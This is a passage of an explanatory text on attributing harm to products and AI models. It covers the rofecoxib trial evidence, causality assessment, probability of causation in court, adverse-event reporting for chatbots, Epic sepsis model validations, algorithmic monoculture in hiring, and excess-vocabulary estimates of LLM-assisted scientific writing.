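The trial that ended rofecoxib's sales tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) covers 2,586 people who had already had polyps and were randomly assigned to take 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for three years. Committees that didn't know who had taken which pill decided which events counted as heart attacks, strokes or other problems caused by blood clots.

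| | People with a confirmed event | Patient-years | Events per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | 46 | 3,059 | 1.50 |
| Placebo | 26 | 3,327 | 0.78 |

The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The study stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck announced the drug's worldwide withdrawal the same day. This time there was no comparison drug whose benefits could explain the difference. Because the researchers had assigned the pills at random, the rofecoxib group was also unlikely to have been much sicker to begin with.

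The difference in rates, 0.72 per 100 patient-years, means roughly one extra event for every 139 years of use. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would have seen less than one extra event a year. Detecting the same relative increase in a rarer illness takes more people. If heavy chatbot use nearly doubled a baseline psychosis risk of 0.2% a year, the figure in the invented town, a trial would need about 25,000 person-years to have as many cases as there were events in APPROVe. That is about four times as many person-years as APPROVe had.

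APPROVe is weak evidence that short courses of rofecoxib were safe. Event rates in the two groups were similar for the first 18 months, but Bresalier and colleagues made the 18-month split only after seeing the results. Graham and colleagues also argued that the trial may have had too few early events to reveal a difference. In their own data, patients who had a heart attack on standard-dose rofecoxib had been taking it for an average of 113 days.

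### Rofecoxib against celecoxib

Graham, of the FDA's drug safety office, and his colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation with more than 6 million members in California. They identified 1.4 million adults who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001, and found 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths among them. For each case they picked four people from the same group, matched by age, sex and region, and checked what everyone was taking on the date of the event. This was a case-control study like the ones on tryptophan, but it used pharmacy records instead of people's memories to establish what they had taken.

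The main comparison was between rofecoxib and celecoxib, the most common alternative in the same class.

| Taking on that date | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | 68 | 196 |
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 |

The odds ratio from this table is (68 × 491) / (126 × 196), or 1.35. Graham and colleagues got 1.32 after allowing for the matching, and 1.59 (interval 1.10 to 2.32) after also adjusting for patients' health. The adjustment raised the figure because the celecoxib users already had worse heart health, which had made celecoxib look more dangerous than it was. For doses of rofecoxib above 25 mg, the odds ratio was 3.58, but that estimate is based on only 10 cases and 8 controls.

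Celecoxib users are a better comparison group than people who took nothing, because someone on celecoxib has much the same complaint as someone on rofecoxib and a doctor who chose the same kind of drug. Graham and colleagues also compared rofecoxib users with a group close to non-users, people whose last painkiller prescription had run out more than 60 days earlier, and the result was less clear (1.34, interval 0.98 to 1.82). People who have stopped taking painkillers may have less pain, move about more and see their doctors less often.

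Comparing users of two chatbots has the same advantage over comparing users with non-users. But the two groups will still differ, as the celecoxib and rofecoxib patients did.

Some of these differences don't appear in any database. Kaiser's files lacked good information on smoking, over-the-counter aspirin use and family history, so Graham and colleagues telephoned a random sample of the controls. Among the 817 who answered, none of these factors differed significantly between users of different drugs. Investigators with access to chatbot accounts could survey a sample of users about sleep, drug use and earlier psychiatric illness.

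Comparing two products of one class hides any harm they share. If two chatbots each doubled the risk of psychosis, a comparison between them would give a relative risk of 1. Celecoxib turned out to be a problematic comparison for rofecoxib for this reason. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) describes a trial of two doses against placebo in 2,035 people. Graham and colleagues acknowledged that the US National Cancer Institute had halted the trial after a safety board found 2.5 times the risk of heart attack and stroke at the lower dose and 3.4 times at the higher one. They saw no such increase among celecoxib users in their own data (odds ratio 0.84 against past users, interval 0.67 to 1.04). So the Kaiser study is good evidence that rofecoxib was worse than celecoxib, but not that celecoxib was safe.

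The same study helped answer whether naproxen had protected patients in VIGOR. Naproxen users had slightly more heart attacks than past users of painkillers (odds ratio 1.14), so naproxen was probably not protective. The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases is much less certain than these comparisons. High-dose prescriptions were under a fifth of the total but account for nearly half of the estimate, because Graham and colleagues applied VIGOR's relative risk of 5 to them. The true relative risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20.

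### Stopping, restarting and judging a single case

A doctor can sometimes test whether a drug is causing a patient's symptoms, even though one patient isn't enough to calculate a relative risk. If the symptoms fade when the patient stops the drug and come back when they restart it, the drug is much more likely to be the cause. Specialists call these two steps dechallenge and rechallenge.

Both feature in the causality categories of the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), one of the most widely used systems for judging individual reports. In outline, the six categories are:

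| Category | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other good explanation, improvement after stopping, and normally a return of symptoms after restarting |
| Probable / likely | Plausible timing, other explanations unlikely, improvement after stopping |
| Possible | Plausible timing, but another illness or drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
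| Conditional / unclassified | More data, which someone is still collecting |
| Unassessable / unclassifiable | Information that is missing or contradictory and that nobody can supply |

In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), three specialists applied these categories to 337 pairs of a drug and a reported reaction. They missed their target for agreement in a first trial run and had to discuss how to read the criteria before trying again. They eventually agreed fairly well, and rated 61% of the pairs "unlikely". Their initial sample contained no "certain" cases, so they had to search for some. Of nearly 1.5 million reports the FDA released in 2024, only 0.4% recorded a reaction that returned when the patient was exposed to the drug again.

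This kind of test works poorly for heart attacks. A heart attack is a single event that can't fade when the patient stops the pills, and no doctor would restart them to see whether it happens again. Most patients also have other risk factors, so a heart attack in someone taking rofecoxib would rarely be rated higher than "possible".

Psychosis can fade and return, so we could in principle learn more from what happens when someone stops using a chatbot and starts again. But people often stop because they have gone into hospital, where they also get medication and sleep, and the recovery could be due to the treatment, the rest or the break from the chatbot. The model may also have changed by the time they start again, as it had when the woman in San Francisco fell ill again. Even a well-documented relapse would then be evidence against the product, or chatbots generally, but not against one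 version.

### Was it more likely than not?

Someone who had a heart attack on rofecoxib might reasonably ask how likely it is that the drug was to blame. A popular answer uses the relative risk (RR):

(RR − 1) / RR = (1.92 − 1) / 1.92 = 48%

In APPROVe, the rofecoxib group had 46 events, but it would have had about 24 at the placebo group's rate. So about 22 of the 46, or 48%, were extra. If nothing distinguishes the 46 patients from one another, it seems to follow that each has a 48% chance of being one of the extra cases.

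In American civil cases, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's product "more likely than not" caused the harm. Some courts have taken this to require a relative risk above 2, because only then does the estimated probability that the product caused a given person's harm exceed 50%. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. It rejected claims that the drug had caused birth defects because the plaintiffs' experts could not show that it had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court also required a doubling of risk in *Merck v. Garza*, a 2011 Vioxx case, and ruled for Merck although a jury had sided with the family of a man who died after taking the drug.

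On this rule, all 46 patients in APPROVe's rofecoxib group would lose if the relative risk were their only evidence, even though the drug probably caused at least 22 of the events. With a relative risk of 2.1, all of them would win. The result also depends heavily on which figure the court picks:

| Result | Relative risk or odds ratio | Formula | Range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
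| APPROVe, all clotting events | 1.92 | 48% | 16% to 68% |
| APPROVe, cardiac events only | 2.80 | 64% | 31% to 82% |
| Rofecoxib against celecoxib | 1.59 | 37% | 9% to 57% |
| VIGOR, heart attacks | 5.00 | 80% | 40% to 95% |

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a more basic objection in a series of papers beginning in the late 1980s. The formula gives the share of cases that are extra, which isn't the same as the share the exposure caused. Suppose rofecoxib brought the event forward by a year in 10 of the 24 patients who would have had one anyway. The drug then contributed to 32 of the 46 events, or 70%. But the total is still 46, so the formula still gives 48%. If the drug had brought forward all 24, it would have contributed to all 46. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities using the number of people who fell ill in each group unless they also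 make assumptions about how the drug works in the body.

A similar problem arises if the exposure helps some people. If rofecoxib had prevented 5 events while causing 27, the excess would be the same 22, but the drug would have caused 27 of the 46, or 59%. Rofecoxib seems unlikely to have prevented events, but chatbots could well prevent crises in some people and cause them in others. In an unbiased study, the formula therefore usually gives a minimum for the probability of causation, so a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the product probably wasn't responsible. Greenland and Robins object to courts treating this minimum as the probability itself.

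The formula also gives an average, which may not fit the individual patient in a court case. In APPROVe, the relative risk was 9.59 for patients with a history of symptomatic artery disease and 1.58 for the rest, which correspond to 90% and 37% under the formula. The interval around 9.59 runs from 1.36 to 416, which is too wide to rely on, but there is no reason to think the true figure is 48% for everyone.

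This matters even more for chatbots. If a model raised the risk of psychosis by a tenth, the formula would give 9%, and no plaintiff could meet a doubling rule. But a chatbot case may include a transcript of the exposure, which no Vioxx case had. If a model told someone to stop their medication and they stopped it the next day, the transcript is evidence about that person's own case, which a population average can't provide.

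### Reporting systems for chatbots

Reporting of harm from chatbots is still patchy. In *AI in Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) notes that governments don't require it and that most people have never heard of the public databases that collect incidents, some of which are built from news stories. Most of the trials Reiter has seen of chatbot harm in health conversations use people pretending to be patients, so there is no equivalent of VIGOR or APPROVe to make up for the missing reports.

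Proposals for better ways to trace AI harms often borrow from medicine. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports about AI systems already in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse-event reporting a "critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. It discusses mandatory and voluntary reporting, and notes that some existing systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward.

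On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Members wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events, and monitoring for overuse and for changes in the model's performance. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that, when discussing children and adolescents, the committee called for monitoring both in trials and in everyday use.

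The meeting had limited relevance to the cases psychiatrists have been describing. Its chair said at the outset that it would focus on medical devices that use generative AI, not on widely available AI tools. At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but no generative AI device for mental health. Several public speakers stressed that people were already using general chatbots for support. Others doubted that ordinary monitoring could keep up with products that change constantly, and two MIT researchers wanted companies to give outsiders direct access to the models for testing. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, made a similar request for therapy chatbots.

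Britain has a similar boundary. People can report harm from regulated digital mental health products through the Yellow Card scheme, which is better known for drug side effects, but some apps are classed as wellbeing products and aren't regulated. In *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad examined whether users would recognise harm and whether building a reporting form into apps and app stores would help. A button inside the chatbot would probably bring in many more reports. It could also skew comparisons between products, because a company that made reporting easier would receive more reports and look worse.

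Liu and Liu (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal, in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*. They want users, caregivers and clinicians to have a standard way to report dangerous advice, mishandled crises and privacy breaches. Each model release would have a change log that outsiders could audit, and companies could return to an earlier version if needed. In their example, a mental health chatbot for young people, the company would disable the faulty feature within 24 hours of a critical event where technically feasible. Liu and Liu describe much of this as conceptual, and they wrote it for dedicated health chatbots. But they also cite OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so a scheme limited to dedicated products would miss much of the exposure.

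The change log could be the most useful part for attribution if each report also records the version. Suppose 10 of 400 reports about one release mention delusions, and 40 of 400 do for the next. The PRR is 4, and most of the users are the same people, with the same reporting form and much the same reporting habits. News coverage could still have changed between the two releases, so investigators would want to look first at reports filed before it did.

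## One model behind many decisions: sepsis alerts and job screening

More than half of US hospitals keep patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks those records for signs of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score can alert staff. Patients don't choose to use the model and most have presumably never heard of it, so this is what Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, so a flaw could have led all of them to overlook the same kinds of patient.

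### The Michigan test

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

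The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it produced alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors had been slow to give antibiotics in 183 of the 843 cases the model caught, so it produced 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner.

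The team also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the team had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to set its own. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The point about thresholds is a fair response to the false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than 1,709 cases. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain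 the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on it.

Much of the gap came from differing case definitions. Epic had developed the model using billing codes for sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

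The test doesn't show how many patients the model harmed, if any. A missed alert delays treatment only if staff would have acted on it, and staff often don't act on alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

### Why a hospital might not notice

A hospital's own check of the model could easily have been reassuring. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of the model's scores for 77,000 patients. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, patients with sepsis scored higher than those without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect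 that the model looked accurate partly because it was picking up signs that doctors were already worried about these patients, such as tests and treatments.

Without such a check, the model's failures were hard to notice, because a patient whose sepsis it missed looks like any other patient with sepsis. The model also scores everyone, so a hospital has no unexposed patients for comparison. The number of cases was less of an obstacle. A hospital with 2,000 admissions and 140 sepsis cases a year could measure an AUC of 0.63 to within about 0.05, which is enough to rule out 0.76. But hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

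Even a hospital that finds a problem can't tell from its own data whether the model or something local, such as its patients or its settings, is at fault. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The Michigan study and a more favourable one from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, could both have been right about their own hospitals. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed the MetroHealth study with Healthcare IT News a few months after the Michigan study (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

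Pooling data from several hospitals helps explain such differences. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between them. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Part of Michigan's poor result may therefore reflect how sick its patients were, but that is still a weakness of the model, and it would also affect other hospitals with very sick patients.

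Pooling can also show that a local complaint is part of a wider pattern. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) aligned records from four health systems by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients triggering an alert rose from 9% three weeks before that date to 21% three weeks after it. By then the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The nurses were right about the increase, and it had happened at other hospitals too. However, the hospitals had the pandemic in common as well as the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues thought the higher share could be explained by cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. They didn't test whether the alerts were accurate.

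Some faults are hard to see until someone compares hospitals. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.931 at the two hospital systems that had supplied its training images, but 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from one training system and 1.2% from the other, so sorting the X-rays by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The model's predictions apparently depended partly on which hospital system an X-ray came from.

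### The revised model

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Epic released the new model in 2022. Hospitals can now train the model on data from their own past patients, and the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied had all done so. During the study, the new model sent the alerts while the old one silently scored the same patients.

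Across 227,091 hospital encounters, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, while the old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Because both versions scored the same patients, a change in the patients can't explain the improvement. The improvement could still have come from the local training rather than the new design, since nobody tested the new model without that training. The new model's alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was.

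Local training also complicates attribution. Two hospitals that say they use "version 2" may have models that behave differently. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Anyone pooling reports of missed sepsis would need to know how each hospital trained its model and where it set the threshold.

The choice of case definition also matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and judged the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of cases among 198,494 encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. If hospitals used different definitions, that difference alone could make one hospital's model look faulty.

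### Five employers, one model

Job applicants can have even less information than hospital patients, because an employer may reject them without giving a reason. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports one man's allegation that software from Workday, a vendor of recruitment and personnel systems, blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. Each employer would have seen only one of those rejections.

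Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so about 32 people are rejected everywhere. If all five use the same deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same application, 20,000 people are rejected everywhere.

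| Wrong rejections | People, if errors are independent | People, with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 40,960 | 0 |
| 2 | 20,480 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 0 |
| 4 | 640 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 20,000 |

The employers wrongly reject applicants 100,000 times in total either way, and an auditor at any one of them would find the same 20% error rate. But 20,000 qualified people now get no offer, instead of 32. An auditor would have to follow the same applicants across employers to see the difference.

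Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) gave this situation its usual name, algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of identical crops that one disease can wipe out. In their model, firms hire in turn from one pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own recruiters, who make more mistakes but different ones. A firm considering only its own interests may do better with the algorithm. But if two firms both use it, they work from the same flawed ranking, so a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates is underrated at both. The firms can make worse hires overall than if both had used recruiters.

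Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to different systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They proposed measuring how often every system fails the same person and dividing that by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the example above, the ratio is 20,000 / 32, or 625.

Whether monoculture is bad overall is less clear. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against relying on the farming analogy. They agree that several algorithms give decision-makers better information than one, provided the one isn't more accurate than the rest. A single excellent model could therefore be better than five poor ones.

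### How often models make the same mistakes

Employers that buy screening models from different companies might expect the models' errors to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

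| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company were only slightly more likely to share errors. On HELM, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies, and about 62% if they came from the same one. Accuracy mattered more, since the rate for models from different companies rose to about 74% when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence that two employers bought from the same company, and may become weaker as models improve.

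Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong. On those questions, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, differing on only about four of some 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Unlike 60% agreement, a match this close suggests a common origin, as it did for the tryptophan whose chemical profile matched Showa Denko's despite its label.

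The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. The models' errors were strongly correlated. The correlation was about 0.65 for models from different companies and only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that could be chance. The 0.65 figure is probably too high, because if the human rater misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

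In a simulated job market, each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. With a single shared model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Some of the applicants without interviews were poor fits, so not every rejection was an error. When Kim and colleagues let each employer hire one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better under a shared model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

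*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares how models from ten providers choose which job applicants to interview. 17.3% of applicants got no interview from any of the models, with the rate ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The rate was 5.6% for base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The shared rejections look like a class effect, which an investigation of any one provider would have missed.

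### Real applicants

Evidence from hiring systems in use is rare because employers don't see one another's decisions and vendors seldom share their records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from the vendor pymetrics, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure things like risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish that employer's current employees from other players, then uses it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. On average, 41.8% of applications weren't recommended, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants.

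Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. About 3% would have got none if each application had independently had the average chance of failing. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with an expected 0.02%. These comparisons are rough because some positions are stricter than others, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and still found clearly more people with no recommendation than expected, for every number of applications.

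Employers' use of the same model explains little of this excess. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers through the same one. More often, different models scored the same game results. Pymetrics kept these results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at several employers during that time.

The same study shows that pooling can also hide a problem. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rough warning line. But when the researchers looked at positions separately, about 11% fell below the line for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An investigator therefore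 needs records from many employers but shouldn't merge them into one total.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether similar rejection patterns occur without a common vendor by reanalysing an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker evidence against pymetrics than it seems, because the experimenters had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences recruiters might have agreed on. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful recruiters would often reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they can show that rejections cluster but not how many were mistakes.

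### Other reasons for shared errors

Even if all the rejections are mistakes, clustering doesn't prove that employers share a model. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 qualified applicants have unusual careers, and each of the five employers independently rejects 80% of them but only 13.3% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 20%, but all five employers reject about 3,280 people, roughly 100 times as many as if every applicant had the same 20% chance of rejection by each employer. This could happen with five unrelated models, or with human recruiters, if they share a prejudice against career gaps.

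*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its analysis of 72 language models first assumes that all questions are equally hard, then allows some to be harder than others. This change greatly reduces the apparent excess of shared errors and sometimes reverses it. The result also depends on which models are compared, since their answers determine which questions count as hard. Kim and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires models to give the same wrong answer, but a question with one especially plausible wrong answer could still lead unrelated models to the same error.

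Models may also share errors because they were trained on the same text, including text that reflects human prejudice. In that case, replacing one company's model with another's might not help anyone.

### Telling the explanations apart

Investigators could start with procurement records, which play the same role as traceback in the tryptophan outbreak. They would need to know which employer used which model and version, on what dates, and with what threshold. Knowing the vendor isn't enough, as a dispute in *Mobley v. Workday* shows. More than 15,000 people have joined that case's age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge in November 2026 to stop them from suing as a group. Workday argued that two different companies had built the three tools at issue, using different data, and that each customer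 decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored these applicants. If Workday is right, the applicants didn't all have the same exposure, and some may have had none. The logs that some laws require for high-risk systems could help settle such disputes.

Investigators could also rerun the same cases through other models. Suppose model A has wrongly rejected 1,000 qualified applicants, and model B wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in general. If B rejects about 200 of the 1,000, which is its usual rate, the errors are specific to A. If B rejects 800, the two models share a weakness. Investigators need B's usual error rate because they chose these applicants from A's wrongful rejections. Almost any other model will reject fewer of them, even if A's errors are not unique to it.

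Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. Because all 495 models came from one vendor, investigators can use the results to compare pymetrics models with one another, but not with competitors' models. To look for shared prejudice, investigators could change only the name on an application, send both versions to models from several companies and to human recruiters, and see whose decisions change.

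A change of vendor would be a useful natural experiment, though there seems to be no published study of one in hiring. Suppose two employers share a vendor and each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. Among qualified applicants who apply to both, 16% are wrongly rejected twice, compared with the 4% expected if the errors were independent. One employer then changes vendor, and the figure falls to 7%. Among similar pairs of employers that kept the same vendor, it falls only from 16% to 15%. The change of vendor would then account for about eight of the nine points, provided the employer didn't also change its job requirements or start attracting different applicants. If the figure hardly moved, the original model could still be the cause, because the new vendor's product might also use it.

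## Traces of a model in text: scientific abstracts and invented citations

Procurement records can show which model an employer used, but most writing has no such record. Someone who suspects that a chatbot wrote a paragraph often has only the text to examine. Researchers have found good evidence in published text that scientists use chatbots on a large scale, but it is much harder to work out which model wrote a particular passage.

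### Excess words

Many people died of COVID-19 without being tested for it, so statisticians estimated the toll from excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They took 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it.

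They then projected each word's share for 2024 from its shares in 2021 and 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. An earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the formula:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

excess = observed share in 2024 − expected share in 2024

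If a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, Kobak and colleagues treated the change as zero, so that projecting the decline forward would not inflate the excess. Suppose a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2% in 2022. At that rate of increase, its expected share in 2024 is 4.6%, so if 9.8% of that year's abstracts contained it, the excess is 5.2 percentage points. These shares are invented, but they did find an excess of 5.2 points for the word *potential*. They concluded that authors had used a language model to write or edit at least 5.2% of 2024 abstracts.

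The true figure must be higher, because a model doesn't put *potential* into every abstract it edits, and some of the abstracts it edits would have contained the word anyway. Kobak and colleagues got a better lower bound by counting abstracts that contained any word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including *crucial*, *insights* and *notably*, gave 13.4. They estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model, or about 200,000 papers a year.

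Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, such as new topics. In 2017, *zika* was 40 times as common as expected. But new topics mostly bring new nouns, as the pandemic did with *lockdown*, whereas the excess words of 2024 were almost all style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. *Delves* was 28 times as common as expected, which a medical discovery is unlikely to explain. Some scientists may have picked up these words from reading AI-written text. Kobak and colleagues can't separate this effect from direct use of AI, but they expect it to be much smaller.

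Differences between groups are harder to interpret. The excess was about 5 points for papers from the United Kingdom and 20 points for papers from China. Chinese scientists may use chatbots more, or British scientists may be better at noticing and deleting words typical of chatbots.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed how much the subtraction can miss. In December 2025, the word *these* appeared in 50% of abstracts in their collection of open-access biomedical papers, compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points. But a model can't add *these* to the third of abstracts that would have contained it anyway, so all of the excess comes from the other 67%:

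lower bound = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

This would be the true share of AI-processed abstracts only if every one of them contained these words. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore used large sets of words, so that almost any AI-processed text would contain at least one, and treated the result as an estimate of that share. They got 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers in December 2025. The figure for full papers is higher partly because it counts a paper if a model helped with any section. For 2024 abstracts they got 31%, more than twice the earlier lower bound, mostly because of the change in method.

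Estimates for other fields vary. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) conservatively estimates that models were used in 18.8% of abstracts in 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports a higher share for astronomy, but it can't separate a change in how many authors use models from a change in how detectable the models are.

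All these estimates depend on how often each word would have appeared without chatbots, which nobody can observe any more. Projections of this baseline become less reliable every year, as people copy the style of chatbots or deliberately avoid it. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) sensibly checks its method by looking for an excess in 2022. Almost no abstract from that year could have involved ChatGPT, so any excess is a false alarm.

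Even a perfect baseline would only reveal the combined effect of all chatbots. Kobak and colleagues say they can't identify which abstracts were written with a chatbot's help or distinguish the influence of different models. ChatGPT was the first widely available chatbot of this kind, but a scientist writing in 2024 could have used any of several.

### Classifiers trained on known outputs

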